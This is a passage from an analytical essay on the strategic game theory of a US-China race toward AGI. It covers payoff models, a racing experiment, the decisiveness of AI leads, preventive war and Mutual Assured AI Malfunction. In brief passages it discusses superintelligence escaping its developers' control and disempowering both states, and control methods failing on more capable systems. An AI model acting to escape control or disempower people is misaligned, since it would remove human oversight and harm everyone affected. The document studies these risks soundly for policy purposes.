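Abraham and colleagues therefore built a repeated version of their model in which the arrival of AGI ends the game. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it does not arrive, the countries receive interim returns from ordinary AI progress and choose again. The interim return is C for each country if both hold back and D for each if both race. If only one races, it gets F and the other gets E. When AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game.

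If each country must pick one course at the start and keep to it, neither can punish the other. Where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint is then stable only if C is sufficiently larger than F, so that a restrained country earns more during the wait than a lone racer. With the grim trigger, the condition (after some rearrangement) is

c + [p/(1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

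The left side is what the cheater loses from a permanent race, which is the shared cost plus the interim returns it forgoes over the expected p/(1 − p) further rounds. The right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival responds, through better odds if AGI arrives in that round and higher interim returns if it doesn't.

Suppose first that the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. The condition is then c > 1.6(1 − p). If c is only 0.2, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 12.5 per cent. A round is the time a country takes to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within a year, a country that needs the whole year to notice and respond can't deter its rival. If it needs only a month, the chance of AGI arriving in that month is about 6 per cent, and restraint is stable.

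Interim returns can help sustain restraint. Let C be 1, D be 0.5 and F be 1.2, so that while the countries wait, joint restraint yields more than a joint race, and cheating yields slightly more than restraint for one round. Restraint now holds if the arrival chance is no higher than about 37 per cent per round. Without punishment it would fail at any arrival chance, because F is larger than C.

But the benefit depends on C being larger than D, and Abraham and colleagues don't specify the size of either return. If racing brings better products and higher profits in the meantime, D may be larger, and a long wait would then make restraint harder to sustain. They also assume that p doesn't depend on what the countries do. A race would presumably bring AGI sooner, which would weaken the punishment by leaving fewer rounds in which to lose interim returns.

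The grim trigger also has a practical fault, since a single mistake ends restraint permanently. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other is cheating, restraint has only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A strategy that forgives one violation would survive a false alarm, but it would also give a cheater more time, which is dangerous if the cheater needs to succeed only once.

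Caring about the future can also make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon argues that states have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect an agreement to last, and he thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the standard theory. Two governments could agree that an AI race was dangerous and still spend years arguing over whose lead a treaty should preserve.

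### How people race in an experiment

The 2026 experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is a limited test of how people behave when they can respond to each other. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company in a technological race against one other participant. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so nobody could plan backwards from a known final round.

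A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Finishing ahead earned a much larger prize of 100 points, which the players split if they tied. Each point was worth two pence. A winner then risked a setback that wiped out all their points from the race. This risk was highest for a winner who had always chosen unsafe development, and half as high for one who had chosen it half the time.

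The table gives the average total for players who make the same choice in every round of a game of average length.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe against unsafe (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At the highest risk level, participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though two players who always chose safe development could expect almost nine times the payoff of two who never did.

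Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference, and participants' taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, didn't predict what they did in the race. The researchers added the 10 per cent version later. Their findings about how players reacted to each other come from exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than a confirmed prediction would be.

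The clearest finding is that players matched their opponents. If an opponent had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of choosing it next were about 2.4 times as high, controlling for the player's own last choice and position in the race. This is roughly how a state would behave in a stag hunt or under a strategy of conditional restraint. This matching doesn't show that players cared about relative gains for their own sake, because there was a prize for finishing first, and anyone who wanted money had to watch the other player's position.

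The evidence is weaker for the claim in the experiment's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result is statistically significant only if the analysis also includes each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead slightly more likely to continue.

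The biggest difference from the AI rivalry is that the risk was private, so a player could avoid it by letting the opponent win. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated which simple strategies would be stable in such a game. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safely and then copy each other. Against an unsafe opponent, a player who does this stays half a step behind and leaves the opponent to face the setback alone. A state cannot protect itself from loss of control this way, because a rival's runaway AI would harm it too.

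## How decisive an AI lead would be

The standard numbers are based on the assumption that a state racing alone is certain to dominate its rival, which may be far too strong. *Decisiveness* is how far a given lead in AI turns into lasting power over the rival. It ranges from very low, when a lead wins export markets but leaves the rival free to refuse any demand, to about as high as possible, when a lead permanently disarms the rival.

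Let *v* be the probability that a lone racer ends up dominating its rival, and suppose the lead otherwise makes no difference to either side. The gain from dominating, g, then becomes 5v instead of 5, and the loss from being dominated, d, becomes 10v instead of 10. The cost of an arms race and the 10 per cent risk per project stay the same. In the RAND model, the corresponding quantity is A − B, the value of coming first instead of second.

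| Shared loss (L) | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | v above 0.60 | v from 0.47 to 0.60 | v below 0.47 |
| 70 | Never | v above 0.83 | v below 0.83 |

Two governments could agree about every aspect of the catastrophe and still perceive different payoff structures if one thinks an AI lead would settle the rivalry and the other doesn't.

### What makes an advantage usable

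Robert Powell's 1991 paper *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* models when a state has reason to worry about a rival's gains. The states in the model care only about their own payoffs, but they still refuse profitable cooperation if a partner could use its larger gains to attack them without losing too much in the fighting. If war would be too destructive for that, unequal gains do them no harm, and they can cooperate again. On this reasoning, an AI lead should frighten a rival only if the leader could use it without unacceptable losses.

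The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied the odds in such a fight with a *contest function*. If two sides commit resources x and y, the first wins with probability

x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The exponent m measures how strongly the result depends on the balance of resources. A side with 20 per cent more resources than its rival wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 86 per cent of the time when m is 10. To have a 90 per cent chance of winning, a side needs nine times its rival's resources when m is 1, but only about 25 per cent more when m is 10.

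A state can be more likely than not to win a fight and still expect to end up worse off. Suppose the winner gains 5 and the loser, now dominated, loses 10. With a 55 per cent chance of winning, the leader expects to lose 1.8 even before counting losses from the fighting itself. With an 86 per cent chance, it expects to gain 2.9, so it should attack only if it would lose less than that in the fighting. A weaker state can therefore protect itself without any hope of winning, provided it can inflict losses greater than the leader's expected gain.

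### Four steps to a decisive lead

Writers who expect a decisive lead usually argue in four steps. First, AI systems take over AI research. Second, a small lead compounds, because the better AI also does better research. Third, the leader turns its advantage into military power before the rival catches up. Fourth, this power is great enough to cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that chip production and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude, so the process could go very far. The leader could also use its early advantage to interfere with the rival's AI projects.

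If all four steps are necessary, v is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Modest doubts about each step can therefore change the game, even if a government thinks every step is likely. When L is 30 and the government gives each step a 90 per cent chance, v is 0.66 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 85 per cent per step, v is 0.52 and the game is a stag hunt. At 80 per cent, v is 0.41 and holding back is dominant.

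### Whether a small lead compounds

The first step is well under way, but it is less clear that automated research will make a lead grow. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites an argument by Brundage and Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. If so, catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. A follower can also *distil* the leader's model, which means training its own model on that model's answers. But the paper allows that AI systems might keep finding more efficient algorithms, which would let progress accelerate despite the diminishing returns from computing power and data.

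Acceleration turns a given lead in time into a larger lead in capability. If the follower is always six months behind, and each side's strength in the contest function is proportional to the capability of its AI, the result depends on how quickly capability doubles.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage | Chance of winning, m = 1 | Chance of winning, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.19 times | 54% | 85% |
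| 6 months | 2 times | 67% | 99.9% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 98% | Nearly 100% |

With a constant doubling time, a fixed lead in months gives the leader the same proportional advantage however long the race lasts. The advantage grows only while automated research keeps shortening the doubling time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question a related assumption, that some level of capability would bring dominance over anyone even one level below. The leader may instead need a wide gap, such as level 30 to its rival's level 15. Delaney also thinks dominance depends on the size of the gap, and that the United States would not automatically gain supremacy by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

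The follower can also close the gap by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means resisting the best-resourced state attackers. If capability doubles every month, a follower that cuts its lag from six months to one by stealing a model faces a twofold disadvantage instead of a 64-fold one. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and that the extreme secrecy needed to prevent a leak could drive away talented staff.

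A stolen model is less useful to a state that can't run many copies of it. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing with the United States even if it had the same models. Theft is therefore a stronger objection when the two sides have similar numbers of chips, or when the leader's advantage comes mostly from its algorithms.

### From better models to military power

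A state that leads in AI may need a long time to turn that lead into military strength. This expectation usually rests on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's 2023 study of electricity and other general-purpose technologies. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary of the view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may limit how quickly AI can help manufacture them. Katzke and Futerman conclude that, if AI follows the pattern of these earlier technologies, a state can remain competitive without being at the technological frontier.

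The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if an AI system designs a brilliant drone swarm, the state still needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests to build it, and the armed forces have to learn to use it. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to the country that uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, and that whether a country can do this will depend more on its government and society than on its AI.

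In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects progress to be slow and uneven. Superintelligence would arrive through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so neither state would suddenly face a rival that was superior in everything. Scientific discoveries would still need to be validated and goods manufactured.

The historical comparison has a weakness, because superintelligent AI, unlike electricity, could help plan its own adoption. It could redesign factories, direct robots and train its users, and so shorten the delays that held back earlier technologies. How much it could shorten them is uncertain, since construction and mining take time however good the plans are.

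The argument from slow manufacturing doesn't apply to cyberattacks, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. Fearon considers a state whose AI could find every hostile intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting. Such an AI could greatly strengthen the state's conventional forces, at least for a time, though he doesn't know whether this capability is realistic. If both sides had such tools, he thinks they might make war slightly less likely, because neither side could trust its own systems to work in a complex attack.

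### Whether nuclear weapons still protect the loser

Even overwhelming conventional strength has limited use against a state that can destroy the attacker's cities. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny fraction of its economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. He thinks conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A guest on 80,000 Hours gives the example of Russia, which is far weaker than the United States in conventional forces but can limit American influence by threatening moves that raise this risk.

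To escape retaliation, a leader would need either to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to stop almost every weapon launched in response. The first strike would have to be extremely reliable. If the payoff is 5 for dominating the rival, −10 for being dominated and −50 for suffering retaliation, the attacker would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that the strike would succeed, even if it were certain to win every other part of the conflict. If it had to destroy 12 submarines, with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all of them would be only about 89 per cent, and it would still have to deal with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks.

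Fearon objects mainly that nobody could test such a plan. An attacker would have to judge the odds that thousands of uncertain steps would all go right, and the rival could make the task harder by adding decoys. He thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely, partly because weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A state that feared such a defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory or release underwater drones near its ports. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could hide their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

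Many of these countermeasures take time. A defender can cut a computer off from outside networks fairly quickly, but moving a submarine fleet into a lake could take years. If AI progress took only months, the leader might act before the rival had adapted. Fearon acknowledges that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation, and that first-strike ability could improve. He still thinks a deliberate attack is unlikely, because few leaders would see enough benefit to justify the risk.

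Fearon's case is strongest on conquest. Nuclear threats are most believable when a state's survival is at stake, so they do less to protect distant territory, allies or economic position. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead too weak to produce domination could therefore still cause serious losses, which v would not include because it covers only domination.

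Governments may not share his confidence, and g and d depend on what governments believe. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. The estimate is of a future Chinese belief, and it includes the possibility that the superintelligence escapes American control and disempowers both countries, so the chance that China would fear American dominance in particular is presumably lower.

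### Fast progress and loss of control

Katzke and Futerman argue that only an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability could make a lead decisive. If the leader pulled ahead gradually, rivals would see the result coming and could intervene, or keep up as the technology spread across borders. The leap would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

The same speed would make AI harder to control. Control methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on a system many times more capable, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next replaces it.

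If both arguments are right, g, d and q1 are all high when progress is fast and low when it is slow. The effect on the game depends on which rises faster. Suppose that when progress is slow, v is 0.5 and each project carries an independent 5 per cent risk, and that fast progress raises v to 1.

| Case | Risk per project | Racing alone pays if L is below | Matching a racer pays if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
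| Slow progress | 5% | 50 | 63 |
| Fast, same risk | 5% | 100 | 168 |
| Fast, twice the risk | 10% | 50 | 89 |
| Fast, four times the risk | 20% | 25 | 50 |

When the risk doubles along with v, the larger prize and the greater danger cancel out, so a state is no more tempted to break joint restraint. But it has more reason to match a rival that races. If L is 80, holding back is dominant when progress is slow, but fast progress at twice the risk produces a stag hunt. If the risk quadruples, both incentives to race weaken, and a rivalry with L at 30 changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

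The link between speed and danger therefore makes racing less tempting only if the expected harm grows faster than the prize. Katzke and Futerman have a reason to think it would, since an AI system able to defeat the world's armed forces would also do far more damage if it escaped control. In the table's terms, L would rise as well as q1.

The argument could fail if the follower couldn't obtain enough chips, because the gap might then widen for years and become decisive without fast progress. It could also fail if small leads are decisive. If m is 10, even a 19 per cent advantage wins 85 per cent of contests. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a slow defeat gives the losing side time to act, which is true, but that side may still be unable to act effectively.

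A sudden military leap could also happen without a sudden rise in general AI ability. A specialised system that could locate submarines might upset the nuclear balance even if it could not escape or resist its builders. It would raise g and d but leave the risk of losing control almost unchanged, which makes racing more attractive, as in the table's second row.

Finally, a state with a comfortable lead might slow down at the most dangerous stage, or use its AI to speed up safety research. Its earlier speed would then have created the lead without determining how much risk it took at that stage. The leader would have to know that it was ahead and trust that its rival couldn't quickly catch up.

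### The American lead in late 2026

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones. A decisive lead is still possible later, but a gap of this size is poor evidence that the United States is close to one. A six-month gap is a small advantage if capability doubles every two years and an enormous one if it doubles every month. The gap also doesn't show how much the outcome of a contest would depend on AI capability, or whether either side could keep its models secret.

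Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticises the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, and why so little of the argument concerns manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. These factors would help determine how quickly either country could turn better AI into usable force, but a comparison of models omits them, along with any systems that either side has not made public.

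Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be acting as though a decisive moment were near. Mazarr describes American officials as confident of staying ahead. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. These beliefs could change quickly if one country made an unexpected leap.

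### Making a lead less decisive

Governments can also act on v directly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and prepare ways to counter an adversary's rapidly improving AI-enabled forces. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their RAND strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win or slow it.

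Mazarr's related proposal includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, improving cybersecurity, and preparing society to function through disruption. He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a country able to absorb accidents and misuse will keep more of the benefits of AI, which gives states a competitive motive to build that ability.

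If both states became resilient enough to lower v from 1 to 0.55, the game with L at 30 would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. The payoff from racing alone would fall from 2 to −0.25. At a v of 0.4, holding back would be the dominant strategy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar change in their own payoff table. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3. Their doubts about decisiveness lower the value of racing alone to 3, and they conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But racing is still no worse than holding back if the rival holds back, and it is better if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race. For a true stag hunt, racing alone has to be worth less than 3. (They intend their numbers only as rankings.)

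Resilience can also lower L, the damage from a catastrophe, which makes racing safer. If v fell to 0.55 but L fell from 30 to 15, racing alone would be worth 1.25, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. The states would have less reason to stop racing, but they would still be better off than before, since each would lose 4.85 instead of 7.7 in a joint race.

One-sided resilience can instead leave no pair of definite choices stable. Suppose American measures lower China's chance of dominating the United States to 0.4, while the United States would still be certain to dominate China by racing alone. With L at 30, China would want to race only if the United States did, whereas the United States would want to race only if China didn't, so one of them would always have a reason to switch. The United States would have a reason to welcome Chinese resilience as well as its own, since a China less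 afraid of American dominance would be less inclined to race.

The states could instead narrow the gap between them. AI Futures' *AI 2040* describes a plan in which AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, while governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would lower v by leaving nobody far ahead, but it would also spread dangerous knowledge to many more developers.

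Some ways of preserving deterrence would create new dangers. Fearon notes that a state worried about AI seizing control of its missiles in flight could program them in isolation and cut off all contact after launch. This would prevent an attacker from commandeering the missiles, but the state would also be unable to call them back.

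## Preventive war as a response to a rival's expected dominance

A state that expects to lose the AI race can race, hold back, or attack its rival's programme before it succeeds. The attack could be sabotage, air strikes on data centres or a full-scale war. The choice between attacking now and waiting depends on how the state's position today compares with the one it expects to have later.

An attack on a rival is *preventive* if it aims to stop the rival from becoming stronger, and *pre-emptive* if the attacker believes the rival is about to strike. Bombing a half-built data centre because of what its AI might do in three years is preventive, while launching missiles because the rival seems about to disable them is pre-emptive. Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both.

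### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would always prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that governments bluff about their strength and resolve, so each can misjudge the other. Another is the *commitment problem*. If State A is about to become much stronger than State B, A may sincerely promise not to exploit its new strength, but no court or world government can hold it to the promise. B can foresee that A will demand more once it is stronger, so B may prefer to fight while the odds are still even.

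Preventive war can occur even when neither state is mistaken or unusually aggressive. In Fearon's model, the two states agree about the balance of power and know each other's aims. B fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, even if it doesn't expect A to attack. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. The United States had no reason to think Iraq would invade American territory, but it relied on oil and didn't want Iraq to control enough of the supply to bargain from strength.

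Fearon traces pre-emptive war to a different source, the advantage of striking first. In his example, two gunslingers each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose a state wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks and 0.3 if it is attacked. If the two sides' costs of war add up to less than 0.4 of the stake, no division of the stake will make both sides prefer peace to striking first. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism explains both preventive and pre-emptive war. A state that declines to strike today shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first tomorrow.

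Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans, but it would have had good reason to break the promise once it was stronger. Even in this case, Fearon doubts that the fear of Russia's rise caused the war by itself, though it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

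### A worked example

Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 in every period. Each values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. (In the standard numbers, being dominated also lowers a state's payoff by 10.) B has a 0.5 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.05 from the next period on, when A has its new AI. The winner keeps the whole stake permanently, and war reduces each side's payoff by c.

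- If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − c = 5 − c.
- If B waits, the most A can offer for peace in the current period is the whole stake, which is worth 1. From the next period, A makes the demands. A war would then be worth only 0.5 − c to B, so unless war is very cheap, A can demand everything and B will give way. Waiting is therefore worth about 1.

B prefers war when 5 − c is above 1, that is, when c is below 4. But if A could commit to an equal division in every period, B would get 5 without fighting and would never attack.

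This example follows Fearon's model, with A's demands capped at the whole stake, and gives A all the benefit of avoiding war once A is the stronger side. Powell instead allows A to concede anything that leaves it no worse off than fighting. Because A would also suffer in a war, it can credibly offer B a little more. War then breaks out if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, the amount the two sides together save by not fighting. Powell's assumption lowers the threshold in the example from 4 to about 1.9.

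The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in nine equal steps. In the first period, fighting is worth 5 − c, but waiting can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − c), or 5.05 − 0.9c. Waiting is better however small c is, and the same holds at every later step, because A can offer B enough in each period to make up for the next small loss of power. Mazarr, who expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, likewise argues that gradual progress will reduce the temptation to attack.

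### Nuclear retaliation and doubts about the lead

The term c covers all the losses the attacker expects from war. Suppose B would lose 1 from the attack itself and another 50 from nuclear retaliation, as in the earlier first-strike example. If the probability of retaliation is e, then c is 1 + 50e, and B attacks only if e is below 6 per cent.

B may also doubt that A's lead will be decisive. Let v again be the probability that it will be, and suppose that otherwise B's chance of winning stays at 0.5.

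| Chance that the lead is decisive (v) | B prefers war if c is below | Highest risk of nuclear retaliation B would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9% |

If v is below about 0.12, waiting is better even if war brings no losses. An open attack on the homeland of a nuclear power could easily carry a higher risk of retaliation than any in the table, so on these numbers nuclear weapons would usually protect the rising state. But on the same numbers, a government convinced that it was about to be dominated could accept a real chance of nuclear war.

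*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar effect in a model of a nuclear standoff, where the threshold for a first strike rises in proportion to how destructive war would be. In its model of an AGI race, by contrast, the threshold for deploying AGI doesn't depend on how bad a disaster would be. This follows from assuming that the loser can't retaliate and that one state's waiting doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe. Where both assumptions hold, nuclear weapons discourage an attack on the rival's project but not the race that might provoke it.

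### How likely an attack is

Estimates of the likelihood of preventive war vary widely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either the United States or China would start a preventive war. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and strikes on its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither of those two states has nuclear weapons.

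Some of these reasons could disappear as AI advances. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war, even if neither side decided to attack the other's laboratories.

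Rendall and colleagues note that disbelief in superintelligence makes preventive war less likely but also leads states to underestimate the danger of losing control. The newsletter Import AI describes a related dilemma in RAND's research, which is that teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become might prepare them for it but might also give them a reason to attack.

That research began with Burdette and Demelash's 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies them to three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

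A state with a temporary monopoly is also a declining state, since its advantage will shrink when the rival catches up. In the worked example, if its chance of winning a war is 0.95 today and will be 0.5 in the next period, fighting now is worth 9.5 − c. It therefore prefers war whenever c is below 8.5, more than twice the threshold for the state that is falling behind. The monopolist's AI might also lower c by weakening the rival's ability to retaliate. The leader may therefore be more dangerous than the laggard, though most discussion of preventive attack is about the laggard.

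Some evidence is less reassuring, but it is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that were behind regularly went to war with the leader. But players in a war game don't suffer the consequences of the wars they start, and the designers' assumptions about AI largely determine what is worth fighting over. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* relies on theory, applying Fearon's two explanations for war to superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state succeeds, mainly because of the commitment problem. However, the commitment problem also arises in many power shifts that end peacefully, so it doesn't show that the risk is high.

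### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want the threat of attack to deter states from trying to dominate through AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries, and they call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage could range from covert interference with an AI project to physical attacks on its facilities. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to try, and the sabotage rarely has to happen. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a scenario in which Washington threatens Chinese data centres and Beijing or Moscow threatens American ones.

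Hendrycks and colleagues hope for a halt under threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count MAIM as a form of racing, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

With the standard numbers and L at 30, racing alone is worth 2 to A and joint restraint is worth 0. Suppose B's sabotage stops A's project with probability m, and a stopped project costs A the 2 it has spent. A then expects 2(1 − m) − 2m from racing, so the threat of sabotage deters A if m is above one half. MAIM is least effective against the states that most want to dominate. If the gain from dominance were 10 instead of 5, racing alone would be worth 7 to A, and m would have to exceed 78 per cent to deter it.

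B must also be willing to carry out the threat. If B holds back while A races, it gets −13. Sabotage that works half the time improves this to −6.5, before subtracting the losses it causes B. B could instead join the race and get −7.7, so sabotage is better only if those losses are below 1.2. If nuclear retaliation means a loss of 50, the risk of it must be below 2.4 per cent. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, B can accept a risk of about 10 per cent. When L is 70, even sabotage that works half the time is worth a risk of almost 14 per cent, because stopping a reckless rival also averts the shared catastrophe.

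Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games and reaches a bleaker result. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma played once, joint cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two states sabotage each other. MAIM, by contrast, relies on sabotage remaining mostly a threat. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play may fail to help because the victim of a successful strike can't punish the attacker in the next round.

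Only Root's last extension favours cooperation. It adds risks that accumulate and threaten the whole system, such as misuse, AI with the wrong goals and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for the two states to cooperate on non-proliferation, much as a larger L does in the payoff table.

### The case against MAIM, and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Mazarr's later summary of their objections, the threat is hard to believe because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also think intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and they see no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence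 before the attack might also be able to block it.

The missing threshold could make MAIM dangerous as well as ineffective. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and either could mistake ordinary progress for one. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first.

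MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state must act. In a nuclear standoff, a state that is unsure what its rival is doing can wait, because it can still retaliate later with its surviving weapons. Under MAIM, waiting too long may make a response impossible, so uncertainty is a reason to act early.

Hendrycks and colleagues present physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe them as holding that sabotage, or the threat of it, is much cheaper and less likely to fail than the alternatives, including massive investment in a race. This partly answers the objection about hundreds of targets, since a state may only need to delay a project rather than destroy a whole industry, but it doesn't supply the missing threshold.

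Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible and that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattacks. MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. A state that protected its data centres well could therefore leave its rival with only the most violent option.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics in an article. Patell and Guest quote the article's claim that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. If the claim is right, reassurance can't replace deterrence, however risky deterrence may be. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja ignore the possibility of deliberately building such trust.

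### Sharing power or giving way

In Fearon's model, a rising state that can transfer or limit the sources of its new strength may want to do so to avoid an attack. He compares this to the "compensation" of classical European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains. A state leading in AI could share its models or computing power, or both sides could accept a limit on how fast they develop AI.

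The concession might have to be large. In the worked example with c at 2, A has to leave B with about a 42 per cent chance of winning a later war, compared with 50 per cent today. The transfer can also create a new commitment problem, because the recipient can use it to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for further concessions. A leading state asked to hand over advanced chips might worry that its rival would use them to take the lead.

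If A keeps its lead, it has to make its promise of restraint believable. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles for the United States. Present behaviour is weak evidence of what a government would do with vastly more power, and a penalty that looks large today could be trivial compared with the gains from dominance. Intentions can also change, since new leaders take office and existing ones may become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

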